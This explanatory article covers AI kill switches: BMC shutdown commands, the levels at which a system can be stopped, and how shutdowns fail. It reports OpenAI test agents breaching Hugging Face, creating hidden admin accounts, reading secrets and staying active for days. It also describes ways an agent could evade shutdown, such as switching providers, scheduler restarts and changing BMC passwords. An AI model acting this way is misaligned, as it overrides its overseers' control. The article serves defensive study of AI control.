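# Remote Off-Switches for Networked AI Systems and How to Secure Them

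## What is a remote off-switch, and what can go wrong with it?

A remote off-switch lets an entitled party stop a device or service from a distance. An electricity company uses one when it disconnects a customer's meter from its own offices, and a data-centre administrator uses one to cut the power to a server in another building. Politicians and journalists usually call the AI version a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses that term for any means by which an organisation can rapidly shut down a process that it believes is contributing to an ongoing harm. Refineries and chemical plants already have such systems. In AI, the switch may stop anything from one chip to a data centre.

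The switch is also a danger, because an attacker who takes it over can stop whatever it controls. *Who controls the off switch?*, a Cambridge paper by Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, made this point about smart electricity meters. Utilities were then starting to install hundreds of millions of them, each with a remote off-switch meant mainly to move customers who fell behind on their bills to a prepaid tariff. Until then, an attacker who wanted to black out a country had to target power stations and transmission lines, which were increasingly well defended. The meters gave attackers a way to cut off electricity without getting past those defences. An AI server is a very different machine, but it also takes orders to stop over a network, and somebody has to decide who may give them.

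### The path of one stop command

Suppose an AI agent running on a rented cluster starts attacking outside computers, and an administrator decides to cut power to its server. NVIDIA's manuals describe what happens next.

Every later step depends on the administrator. The company has to trust that the administrator has picked the right machine and that whoever is using the login is its rightful holder.

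The administrator works at a management console, a program for running many machines from one place. In NVIDIA's large clusters, operators carry out power operations through a console called Mission Control, according to NVIDIA's *System Control and Configuration*. One of its components, Base Command Manager, manages the individual machines, so it needs a way to log in to each one. NVIDIA's *Out-of-Band Management* shows an administrator retrieving a server's management address, username and password with a few typed commands. Anyone who controls the console can therefore stop every machine it manages, and an intruder can copy the passwords for later use.

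The command travels from the console over the management channel, which people use to configure, update, restart or stop a device. The working connection carries the device's ordinary traffic, which for an AI server means users' requests, the model's answers or the data of a training run. Cutting the working connection isolates a server but leaves it running.

Engineers can separate management traffic from ordinary traffic physically, with separate cables and switches, or they can send both over the same equipment and separate them with software. The US National Security Agency rates physical separation as the most secure choice, but also the more expensive one. NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) warns that machines on the ordinary network may capture management traffic if the two share equipment. It also describes a flaw that designers often overlook. If both networks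 rely on one login server, an intruder who breaks into that server from the ordinary network can cross to the management network. The guidance is about routers, switches and similar equipment, but its reasoning isn't specific to them.

NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a cluster of 576 servers whose management ports sit on an "out-of-band" network, the industry term for a separate management path. In this design, that network and the one for ordinary cluster services share the same physical network, and software keeps them apart. *Management Servers* also connects both of the computers that run the console, Base Command Manager, to each network. For a single server, *Connecting to DGX B200* recommends an isolated, dedicated management network, with separation by software as the fallback. In either case, the administrator relies on the network to deliver the command and to block other people's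 commands.

The command finally reaches the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can control the server's power and firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) even when the main system is down. This control makes BMCs useful to administrators but worrying to security officials. Announcing joint guidance with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, NSA (2023) called BMC firmware "highly privileged" and said organisations frequently overlook its defence. An attacker who controls the BMC can run a critical server remotely and bypass the usual security tools.

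NVIDIA's servers accept requests in Redfish, a standard from the industry body DMTF for managing hardware through web requests. NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray* shows an administrator sending the BMC a username, a password and one instruction, "ForceOff". The request carries no signature and no record of who decided on the shutdown, so the password is the only proof that the sender may give the order. The examples also turn off the check of the BMC's certificate, the electronic credential that confirms the right machine is answering. An operator who copied them unchanged could send the password to an impostor on the management network.

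Software inside the BMC then carries out the request. *OpenBMC State Management and External Interfaces* (Geissler, 2020) describes this process in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware. A small web server receives the request and translates "ForceOff" into an internal command, "Chassis.Off", for the part of the firmware that handles power. A gentler command, "GracefulShutdown", becomes "Host.Off" and gives the operating system time to close its programs. "GracefulShutdown" works only if the operating system responds to it, so an administrator facing a compromised server would want "ForceOff". Even then, a BMC running an attacker's code could accept the command, report success and leave the power on.

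A successful shutdown can also be undone. The BMC keeps running after the server goes down, and anyone with the same password can send it the "On" command. Another setting controls what happens after a power cut. The server stays off under "AlwaysOff", but under "AlwaysOn" it restarts as soon as power returns, so an operator who unplugged it at the rack would have to keep it unplugged.

Commands can also reach the controller from inside the server. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* explains that an administrator can set up an internal network link between the DGX B300's main system and its BMC. A program with administrator rights on the server and the BMC's password could then send commands to the controller that is meant to stop it, for instance to change the password the operator relies on. This matters more for an AI server than for a meter or a printer, because the program may be the AI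 agent the operator is trying to stop.

### Five parties and two failures

The owner holds title to the device. The operator runs it day to day, and may be a hosting company or a tenant. The vendor made it and usually signs its firmware. The authoriser holds the keys that make a stop command or an operating licence valid. An operating licence is a signed permission that lets a device run for a limited time or amount of work, after which the device stops by itself. The attacker is anyone who tries to use or disable the switch without being entitled to.

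In the example above, the authoriser is whoever holds the BMC's password. A company that buys, houses and runs its own servers is owner, operator and authoriser at once. Often, though, different parties hold these roles. An owner may keep a server in the building of a co-location provider, a firm that rents out space and power. In that case, NVIDIA advises reaching the BMC through a secure route such as a VPN, an encrypted tunnel across the internet. The owner's stop command then depends on a connection and a building that other firms run.

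Smart meters show how complicated control of a remote off-switch can become. In the British system that Anderson described, six energy suppliers used meters from three main makers, ownership of a meter passed to the new supplier whenever a customer switched, and the government planned to relay all messages through its own central hub. The right to cut off a house's energy supply could therefore pass to another company while the same meter stayed in place. Feldgoise and colleagues note a similar problem with AI, where the party with technical control of a kill switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

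Governments may also gain the power to order a shutdown without holding any keys themselves. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a bill before the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would require the companies to keep the means of carrying it out. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a panel convened by California's governor has recommended similar powers for state officials when a company refuses to act.

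A remote off-switch involves so many parties that it can fail in two opposite ways. One is a false stop, a shutdown that no authorized party ordered, which can result from a stolen password, a forged command or a faulty update. The other is a missed stop, in which an authorized party orders a shutdown that doesn't happen. This may be because the network is blocked, a password has changed, the firmware is corrupted or an approver is asleep.

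One break-in can cause both failures. In Anderson's worst case, an attacker takes over the computer that controls a country's electricity meters, commands them all to cut the supply, and then has them replace their cryptographic keys with ones the supplier does not know. The first command is a nationwide false stop, and the second leaves the supplier unable to control its own meters. The scenario is hypothetical, and its most frightening part, the weeks electricians would need to visit millions of homes, does not apply to AI servers, which are housed together in staffed buildings. But an attacker could still lock out a server's operator, because an intruder who can turn off a server through its BMC can usually change the BMC's password as well.

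### How a device can check an order

A password is weak proof of who sent a command, because anyone who learns it can give orders. Cryptography offers stronger proof, and engineers use a few of its terms when they discuss off-switches.

With a shared secret key, the sender and the device store the same secret number. The sender uses it to compute a short code from the order, and the device repeats the calculation and accepts the order if the two codes match. However, a thief who extracts the key from the device can compute valid codes too. A digital signature avoids this weakness by using a pair of keys. The authoriser signs with a private key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so a thief who takes the device apart learns nothing that helps to forge an order.

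In Anderson's sketch of a meter system, the supplier sends each meter a signed message containing a shared key, and later "off" and "on" messages rely on that key alone. He expected gas meters to need shared keys because they must run for 15 years on one AA battery and their slow processors might take a minute to do a single public-key calculation. Servers have ample power and computing capacity, so this reason for using shared keys doesn't apply to them.

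Even a genuine order can do harm if an eavesdropper records it and sends it again later. A nonce, which is a value used only once, prevents this. The device issues a fresh random number as the nonce, the authoriser includes it in the signed order, and the device rejects any order that contains an old one.

The private key is then the only thing worth stealing. Authorisers can keep it in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs messages without revealing the keys. An intruder who takes over the computer connected to an HSM may get it to sign a false order while the access lasts, but cannot extract the key.

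Attestation is a statement, signed by a device's hardware, that proves to the authoriser what the device is and what firmware it runs. An operator could use it to find a BMC with altered firmware and replace it before an emergency.

An authoriser can also be a group. A quorum is a rule that at least k of n key holders must approve a command before it is valid, so one stolen key or one rogue employee is not enough to authorise it.

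### Why protection against one failure invites the other

Suppose a cluster's operator lets the administrator on duty stop the cluster without anyone else's approval, and that administrator answers nine in ten emergency calls. After a scare about stolen passwords, the operator requires a second person to approve. This makes a false stop harder, because a thief now needs two people's credentials, but it also makes a genuine stop less reliable. If the second person is as likely to answer as the first, and independently so, both will answer only 81% of the time, and unanswered calls will block 19% of genuine stops instead of 10%. The operator can reduce these failures by letting any two members of a larger group approve, but that gives a thief more credentials to try.

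Designers of nuclear command systems are familiar with this problem. Anderson observes that if one presidential aide carried the only firing codes, an attack on the leadership could leave the arsenal "intact but useless". The designers therefore arranged for authority to pass quickly to successors, and for some weapons to respond to combinations of more junior officers. Each addition makes a missed command less likely but increases the number of people who could give a false one.

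Anderson suggests about fourteen days' notice before a meter moves to prepayment, which would reveal a mass attack well before it took effect. The delay does little harm when the purpose is to collect a debt, but a shutdown delayed that long would come too late to stop an AI agent in the middle of a cyberattack. He also rejects giving every household an emergency "on" button, because people who steal electricity would press it. An AI operator who did not want to comply with a shutdown order could abuse a local override in the same way.

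Some measures reduce both the risk of a false stop and the risk of a missed one. After a factory reset, the BMC in NVIDIA's compute trays accepts "admin" as username and password, and NVIDIA tells customers to change them immediately. An attacker who finds them unchanged can turn the server off, or can lock the operator out and keep it on. A new password makes both harder. Once an operator has taken simple precautions like this, adding approvals, delays and overrides can reduce one risk while increasing the other. How far to go with them depends on what the machine does. Wrongly shutting off a house's heating in winter can kill someone, while failing to stop a server that is attacking a hospital may do more harm than losing an hour of computing.

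### Stopping a machine and stopping a model

An AI model is a set of files that can be copied, so cutting the power to a server stops only the copy running there. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that a power shutdown best suits a middle range of cases, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that the authorities can identify. One of the five ways they expect a shutdown order to fail is that the authorities cannot find the hardware.

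How much this matters depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block the account or disconnect the chips involved. If an agent has escaped without its company noticing, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that several broader switches may be needed, held by parties who would have to coordinate. California's panel also accepts that models already deployed on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news report by Al Bayan on the panel's recommendations. The panel therefore wants independent technical bodies to test regularly, before any emergency, whether advanced models can resist a shutdown or copy their components to other servers.

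## Where can a networked AI system be switched off?

An AI system in use needs accounts to log in with, a service that runs the model, software that assigns work to machines, the machines themselves, a network, a building and electricity. Removing any one of these may stop the system, and different parties often control them.

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe the options in three terms. An intervention level is a layer of the technology at which somebody can stop the system. An intervention owner has technical control at that level and can carry out an order to stop it. An intervention action is what the owner does, and each level offers both narrow and broad actions. A network owner, for instance, can block one address or cut the links between many. Before ordering a stop, officials would need to know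 where the incident comes from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who can take that action and how to reach them. They would also need a way to check that the action worked.

In their October 2026 Brown University white paper, Colgan and colleagues arrange the responses as a ladder of six rungs, the last of which is the costliest and least precise. Rung 1 is detection and monitoring, which alerts people that they need to act but does not stop the system. On rung 2, the developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network or revokes its credentials. On rung 3, the developer shuts down the model, and on rung 4, the data-centre operator shuts down the building. On rung 5, the authorities compel a network disconnection, and rung 6 is disconnection from the electricity grid. The table matches seven places to stop a system with these rungs. The ladder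 has no rung for the job scheduler or the single server, although an operator can easily use either.

| Level | Who controls it | Smallest thing it can stop | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and credentials | Cloud provider, developer, or the outside service that issued the account | One account or key | 2 |
| Model service | Developer, or the company hosting the model | One customer's use of one model | 3 |
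| Job scheduler | Operator | One job | None |
| Single server | Operator or hosting company | One machine and everything on it | None |
| Network | Operator; outside the building, internet carriers and exchanges | One address | 2 or 5 |
| Whole facility | Data-centre operator | One building | 4 |
| Grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | One site's connection | 6 |

### Accounts and model services

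Revoking a credential is the most precise stop, and the victim of an attack can often do it without help. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach, without needing to know who the intruders were or where they were running. Agents from the same kind of test were still active on OpenAI's machines six days later.

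Revocation fails when an agent holds credentials that nobody knows about. OpenAI reports in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its staff eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created on one internal system. Blocking the account that OpenAI had issued to the agents would have left all 22 in place.

At the next level, the company that runs a model can stop answering requests, either from one customer or from everyone. Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security professor at the University of Toronto, says in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that in the simplest case, whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing power. That works as long as the agent is still running where its deployer put it.

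A developer that has handed over its model can't switch it off. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and turns it into an agent for commercial cyber operations on leased machines. The developer's contract limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no technical control over the agent, so the developer couldn't shut it down if it started breaking into hospital networks.

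An agent may also keep running after its model is switched off. An agent is a model plus a harness, the program that passes instructions to the model and acts on its replies. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that a harness can switch providers. If OpenAI cut it off, the harness could move to Anthropic, then to a private cloud model from another American company, and finally to a Chinese one. Nguyen says a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

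That claim is too strong for most incidents. A harness has to run on some machine and needs an account with each commercial provider it moves to, so investigators can also look for the machine and the accounts. But his example shows that a provider who blocks a rogue agent may only cause it to move to a competitor.

### Schedulers and servers

A job scheduler is software that decides which machine runs each job. Large services use one because machines break down, and they set it to restart any job that disappears. This is the main reason turning off a server may not stop what was running on it.

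Suppose an operator has 12 servers and sets the scheduler to keep eight copies of an AI agent running, each on its own server, which leaves four servers idle. The agent starts attacking outside computers, and an administrator sends "ForceOff" to one of the eight busy servers. That server shuts down and stops sending its regular signal to the scheduler. After a minute without a signal, the scheduler registers the copy as lost and starts a new one on an idle server. The new copy loads the same model files and resumes from the last saved point. Three minutes after the shutdown, eight copies are running again.

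If the administrator needs five minutes to find and stop each server, the first four shutdowns have almost no effect, because an idle server replaces each server that stops. The fifth shutdown leaves seven copies running, and the twelfth stops the last copy, an hour after the administrator began. If the operator has also set the system to rent extra machines whenever it runs short, the administrator may never stop every copy.

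The administrator should instead have told the scheduler to keep zero copies running. The scheduler would then have stopped all eight and restarted none, while any other jobs on those machines kept running. This is faster than cutting the power, but anyone with the scheduler's password can change the number back to eight. Some operators also use a deployment program that compares the scheduler's settings with a stored plan and corrects any difference, so it can restore the eight copies if the plan still lists them. The service stays off only if the change reaches all the software set to restart it. A careful administrator would change the stored plan and the scheduler, revoke the credentials that could undo the change, and only then turn off the servers.

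Automatic restart also protects against a false stop. An attacker who has stolen one server's password can turn off that server, but users will hardly notice. An operator who disabled restarts to make shutdown easier would lose this protection. Keeping restarts and giving the people who handle emergencies access to the scheduler makes more sense.

A hosting company may not control the scheduler that runs an AI system. A customer who rents bare machines can run its own scheduler, which the hosting company cannot see or command. The company can then only turn off servers, and if the customer also rents from other companies, the scheduler may move the work to their machines. Shutting down a server is still useful when only one machine is affected or when an attacker controls the scheduler. It fails if an attacker has already taken over the server's controller.

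### Networks and buildings

Operators can isolate an agent from inside the building by changing the settings on their own network equipment, though this doesn't stop the agent from running. OpenAI's staff did this on 20 July, at first blocking all outbound network access from the workloads in the affected research environment. To isolate an agent from outside the building, the authorities would have to approach internet carriers, exchanges and co-location firms. Colgan and colleagues warn that missing one path is enough to defeat such a shutdown, and that the legal powers to compel it are ill-suited, untested or both.

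Cutting a building's internet connection can also make it harder to shut down the servers inside afterwards. If the management channel runs over the same connection, an administrator elsewhere can no longer send them a stop command, and someone has to go to the building.

An AI system is easier to switch off from inside the building. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping AI in one building or data centre "could be trivially easy", since it might only mean pulling a plug. That is right if the data-centre operator cooperates, because its staff can turn off both the main supply and the backup power. Colgan and colleagues point out that the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and that a court order to overcome its refusal takes time.

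A facility stop also shuts down everything else in the building. Papernot expects this disruption to grow as businesses and public services come to rely on AI, because legitimate work would stop along with the rogue system. Shutting down one building may also not be enough, because companies spread their AI systems over many data centres around the world (The Indian Express, 2026). Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues infer that the sites able to run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those able to train it.

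### The grid supply

Officials would turn to the electricity grid only after the other options had failed. Colgan and colleagues expect this to happen if the developer refuses to act, cannot act, or has lost control of its own computers, or if nobody can agree quickly enough that there is an emergency. A capable AI system might also interfere with its own shutdown, so officials should not assume that several switches would fail together only by chance.

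But cutting the grid supply may not turn off the machines. Colgan and colleagues report that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that severed their grid connection. Their summary doesn't name the events, but the most likely candidates are those in northern Virginia in July 2024 and July 2026. Savalia (2026) also links these two in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, treating the 2024 event as a precedent for the 2026 one.

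In July 2024, a voltage fluctuation caused 60 data centres to disconnect from the grid at once, according to the Belfer Center's *Project on Grid Integration*. Together they had been drawing 1,500 megawatts. ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* reports that they switched to their own generators and stayed off the grid for several hours because they did not switch back automatically.

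The 2026 event was about twice as large. Dominion Energy, the local utility, said that a transmission line failed on the morning of 22 July and that the data centres' own controls disconnected them from the grid and started their backup power (Shafaqna, *Sudden power outage at Virginia data centers*, 2026). The disconnected load was more than 3,000 megawatts, or about 3% of demand at that moment, according to ServerNews, which cites the regional grid operator, PJM. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026) gives roughly 3,800 megawatts. The computers had backup power within seconds.

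Two other Virginia events fit the description. In February 2025, about 40 data centres switched to backup power together after a fault on a high-voltage line, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid, a Sudden Drop in Demand* (2026). Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing the state's environmental agency, reports that a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County that summer and that the data centres it served used backup power for several days. If Colgan and colleagues meant the fire, their finding is stronger, because an AI agent could do a great deal in several days.

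The equipment works so quickly because it responds to any drop in voltage, whatever the cause. A data centre's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) is a bank of batteries that takes over until the generators start. On 22 July the voltage dipped for only a few cycles of the alternating current, a small fraction of a second, without a real outage. That was enough for the UPS systems to disconnect from the utility, according to *Three Points on One Interconnection* by kilovar1959, a pseudonymous blogger who monitors the grid's frequency from home. A utility that deliberately cut the supply would set off the same response.

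Nobody was trying to stop an AI system during these events, and nobody blocked fuel deliveries or ordered the data centres to turn off their generators. The events show that a data centre can keep running for hours or days without grid power, but not that it could do so indefinitely. An authority that controlled the roads could probably wait until the fuel ran out. That delay might be acceptable if the agent were doing damage slowly, but not if it were copying itself to other sites. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere before anyone detects it and issues an order.

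Some new data centres will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count by Occam Edge, a risk-analysis firm, of 12 projects that plan to generate most of their power on site, with an announced capacity of about 10,600 megawatts. When the gas turbines at a much smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, the site ran on diesel generators. Stopping a site like this would mean shutting down both the turbines and the generators, which are on the data centre's own land.

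The effect of a grid cut is also hard to verify from outside. When a data centre leaves the grid, the utility sees the same fall in demand whether the computers have stopped or are running on generators. ServerNews notes that utilities and PJM still need real-time tools that show how much load has moved to backup power and when it will return.

Finally, cutting off many data centres at once would endanger other electricity users. Power stations have to match demand constantly, and when demand suddenly falls, the grid's frequency rises. On 22 July the frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to almost 60.1 and took about ten minutes to settle. Instruments recorded the disturbance as far away as Chicago. The grid withstood it, but an official disconnecting a whole cluster of data centres would be wise to do it in stages, which would slow the shutdown.

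### How long OpenAI took to stop its own agents

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI faced none of the legal obstacles that a government would. It owned the models, ran the tests and could stop both whenever it chose, but it first had to realise that there was a problem.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity, which staff traced to the test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after a shared software server failed, staff found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system with tighter restrictions, but did not stop the models. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet early on 8 July.

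The agents first extracted internal data from one of Hugging Face's production machines at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the intrusion continued until 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face published an account of the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

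Unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems triggered another alert from the company's monitoring tool at 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days after the first theft of data from Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the active test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert, and found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July.

Between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud store and created a new administrator account. Staff deleted that account at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the runs. That day they also blocked ExploitGym from starting again anywhere in the company's research environment, so that nobody could relaunch the test by mistake or habit.

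Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the internal research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model most responsible for the attack, along with models derived from it. On 29 July staff found that another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family was still handling a little traffic. Stopping the last known copy took ten days from the alert, even though the machines belonged to or served a single company. Officials searching for copies on other people's machines would probably need longer.

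Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, and staff looked at the right test and had the power to stop it. They decided to let it run, and a faster switch would not have changed that decision.

Under a new OpenAI rule, staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The company is also building tools to stop tests by type of agent, workload or task, and a system to end tests automatically if the staff on call do not respond. These measures will probably cause more false stops. A false stop does little harm to an internal test, since OpenAI can run it again, but automatically shutting down a service that hospitals use would need much stronger evidence.

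OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An earlier alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

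## How have attackers used remote off-switches?

Attackers have stopped other people's machines by stealing an administrator's access, forging a stop signal that receivers don't authenticate, and breaking into the network used to manage the machines. The best-documented cases involve laptops, trains and satellite modems, not AI servers. They are relevant to AI off-switches because the attackers mostly used deliberately built controls.

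### Stryker: stolen administrator access

Stryker, a medical-technology company based in Michigan, has about 56,000 employees in 61 countries. It managed their laptops and phones with Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that lets administrators control devices anywhere from one web console. Intune can also erase a device remotely. Companies use this remote wipe, for example, to keep a thief from reading the data on a stolen laptop.

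On 11 March 2026, attackers used the remote wipe command against Stryker itself. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that day, citing an anonymous source, that they appeared to have sent it to every connected device. Paganini (2026), in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, relays a fuller report that the news site BleepingComputer got from an unnamed source. According to that source, the attackers took over an administrator's account, created a Global Administrator account (the type with the widest powers in Microsoft's system) and wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC.

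If this account is right, the commands came from Stryker's own management service, so a laptop that checked their origin would still have carried them out. Digital signatures don't protect against someone who has logged in to the console authorized to issue commands.

Stryker said at first that it had found no malware, and several news outlets repeated this. On 23 March it corrected itself in its running notice, *Customer Updates* (2026). Investigators had found a malicious file that the intruders used to run commands and hide their activity, although the file could not spread. The intruders could erase laptops without this file because Intune can erase them itself, though they may have needed the file to stay hidden.

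Nobody has published a verified count of the wiped devices. Handala, the group that claimed the attack, said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. BleepingComputer's source put the number at nearly 80,000. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, later told investors that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops, according to MedTech Dive. His is the only figure from a named person at the company, and it is consistent with 80,000 if most of the other devices were phones. Handala's figure would mean more than three devices for every employee, and CyberScoop's *Medtech giant Stryker says it’s back up after Iranian cyberattack* notes that the group has been accused of exaggerating its attacks. A briefing from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026), repeats the 200,000 figure as fact at one point.

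Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian activist group, but the security firm Palo Alto Networks links it to Iran's intelligence ministry. The group said it was retaliating for a missile strike on an Iranian school. Unlike criminals who want a ransom, Handala had no reason to keep the victim's data recoverable.

The wipe also erased phones that Stryker did not own. KrebsOnSecurity quotes an employee who told the Irish Examiner that "anyone with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had their devices wiped." Mishcon de Reya recommends that companies manage only the work apps on personal phones, so that Intune cannot erase the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker* describes unverified Reddit posts in which employees said the wipe had removed their login codes, locking them out of their accounts. An AI operator could be locked out in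 the same way if it keeps its emergency logins on laptops that an intruder can erase from the management console.

### Three hours of commands, three weeks of recovery

On the day of the attack, Stryker filed a *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that listed companies send to the US Securities and Exchange Commission after important events. The company said it did not know how long a full restoration would take. In a second *Form 8-K*, dated the next day, it reported that order processing, manufacturing and shipping were still disrupted. In Ireland, the company sent more than 5,000 workers home. Hospitals had to reschedule some operations planned for the week of 16 March because personalised implants had not shipped in time.

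Most of Stryker's manufacturing sites were running again after about two weeks, according to TechCentral.ie's *Stryker restores most manufacturing after cyberattack* (2026). The company called itself "fully operational" after three weeks. Its sales grew by 2.6% in the first quarter, compared with at least 10% in every quarter of the year before, though Lobo told investors that Stryker had not permanently lost any business.

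The recovery took so long partly because a wipe destroys data. If the attackers had only turned the laptops off, most employees could have pressed the power button and gone back to work. A false stop of AI servers would similarly do far less damage if the attacker could cut the power but not erase the disks or replace the firmware. Many management systems allow all three actions from the same login.

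Stryker's medical products, including its defibrillators and connected hospital beds, kept working because they did not depend on the company's office network. Several of its hospital communication services ran on Amazon's or Google's cloud instead. One of those services, Vocera Ease, used Microsoft's account system, Entra ID, to check logins, but Stryker says the attack did not affect that component. If the intruders had also taken over those logins, running the service on another company's cloud would have offered little protection.

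Mishcon de Reya reports that a number of hospitals disconnected from LIFENET, even though Stryker said it was functioning normally. Ambulance crews use LIFENET to send a patient's heart readings ahead to the emergency department so that treatment can start sooner. The hospitals had no quick way to confirm that the service was safe, but disconnecting risked delaying treatment for heart-attack patients. If an attacker wiped part of an AI company's fleet, the company's customers might likewise disconnect from servers the attacker never reached.

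### Would a second administrator have prevented it?

A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged American organisations to tighten control of their device-management systems. Stryker and Microsoft contributed to the alert. It recommends giving administrators fewer powers, making their logins harder to steal, and requiring a second administrative account to approve drastic actions such as wiping devices. The advice is written around Intune, but CISA says the principles apply to other management software.

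Security specialists call the first recommendation least privilege. Each administrator can use only the commands their job requires, and only on the devices they manage. If a company divides 80,000 devices into 20 equal groups, each with its own administrators, a thief with one of their accounts can wipe at most 4,000 devices. But this would not have limited the Global Administrator account that intruders reportedly created at Stryker, because that kind of account controls every group. Least privilege works only if a company also keeps such accounts rare and makes them hard to create.

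CISA's second recommendation is phishing-resistant login, which typically uses a physical key that responds only to the real website, so an employee who lands on a fake login page has no code to give away. Ordinary two-step login was probably already in place. VPN Central's *CISA urges companies to lock down Microsoft Intune after Stryker cyberattack*, an article on a blog that earns commissions from product links, says Microsoft began requiring it for Intune administrators in late 2024. A physical key would have helped if the intruders got the first account through a fake login page, but not if they used malicious software that waited on an administrator's laptop until the administrator logged in.

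The third recommendation, which Microsoft calls Multi Admin Approval, is the most relevant to off-switches. When one administrator requests a wipe, Intune carries it out only after another approves it. According to VPN Central, the rule also covers commands that programs send through Intune's API, so an attacker could not avoid it by writing a script. Mishcon de Reya argues that this control would have "significantly constrained" the attackers' ability to wipe devices en masse.

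That is convincing for a thief who has one ordinary administrator's account, but less so for one who can create new accounts, because CISA asks for approval by a second account and one intruder can control both. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* quotes Microsoft's advice to also require approval for changes to administrators' roles in Intune. This partly closes the gap, but Global Administrator is a role in Entra ID, not Intune, so an approval rule inside Intune may not cover the creation of a new Global Administrator. Mishcon de Reya therefore also recommends an Entra ID setting that requires administrators to request their powers each time they need them and get approval before using them.

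An approval rule might have reduced the damage even if the intruders could eventually have bypassed it. They would have had to create an approver first, which takes time and leaves traces that a monitoring team could notice. At the reported speed of the attack, stopping it ten minutes sooner would have saved more than 4,000 devices.

An AI operator can't simply copy the rule, because waiting for a second approver can delay an urgent stop. A better policy would let one person stop a single job or server but require a second person's approval to stop the whole fleet, erase disks or replace firmware. The first person should not be able to create, reset or borrow the second person's account.

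### Messer: an administrator who locked out the others

Strong logins don't stop an attacker who is authorized to log in. In 2023 an engineer at Messer North America, an industrial-gas company, cut off the other administrators' access to its network in New Jersey, and the company received a demand for $750,000. US prosecutors said in 2024 that the extortion email threatened to shut down 40 of the company's servers a day until it paid. According to *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026), court records describe plans to target thousands of computers. The engineer was sentenced to 32 months in prison.

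The threat to the servers was a false stop used for extortion. The lockout could have led to a missed stop, because the people who should have been able to intervene no longer could. If deleting an administrator's account or changing its password had required a second person's approval, the engineer would have needed an accomplice. The company could also have kept an emergency account that no single administrator could remove. An AI company has the same reason to protect the logins of the people who would stop its models, including from one another.

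### Poland: a stop signal with no authentication

Polish trains carry a safety system called Radio-Stop. A driver or dispatcher who sees danger transmits a short sequence of tones, and trains within range brake automatically. Because the receiver does not check who sent the tones, anyone with a suitable transmitter can stop a train, as Andy Greenberg explained in Wired's *The Cheap Radio Hack That Disrupted Poland's Railway System* (2023).

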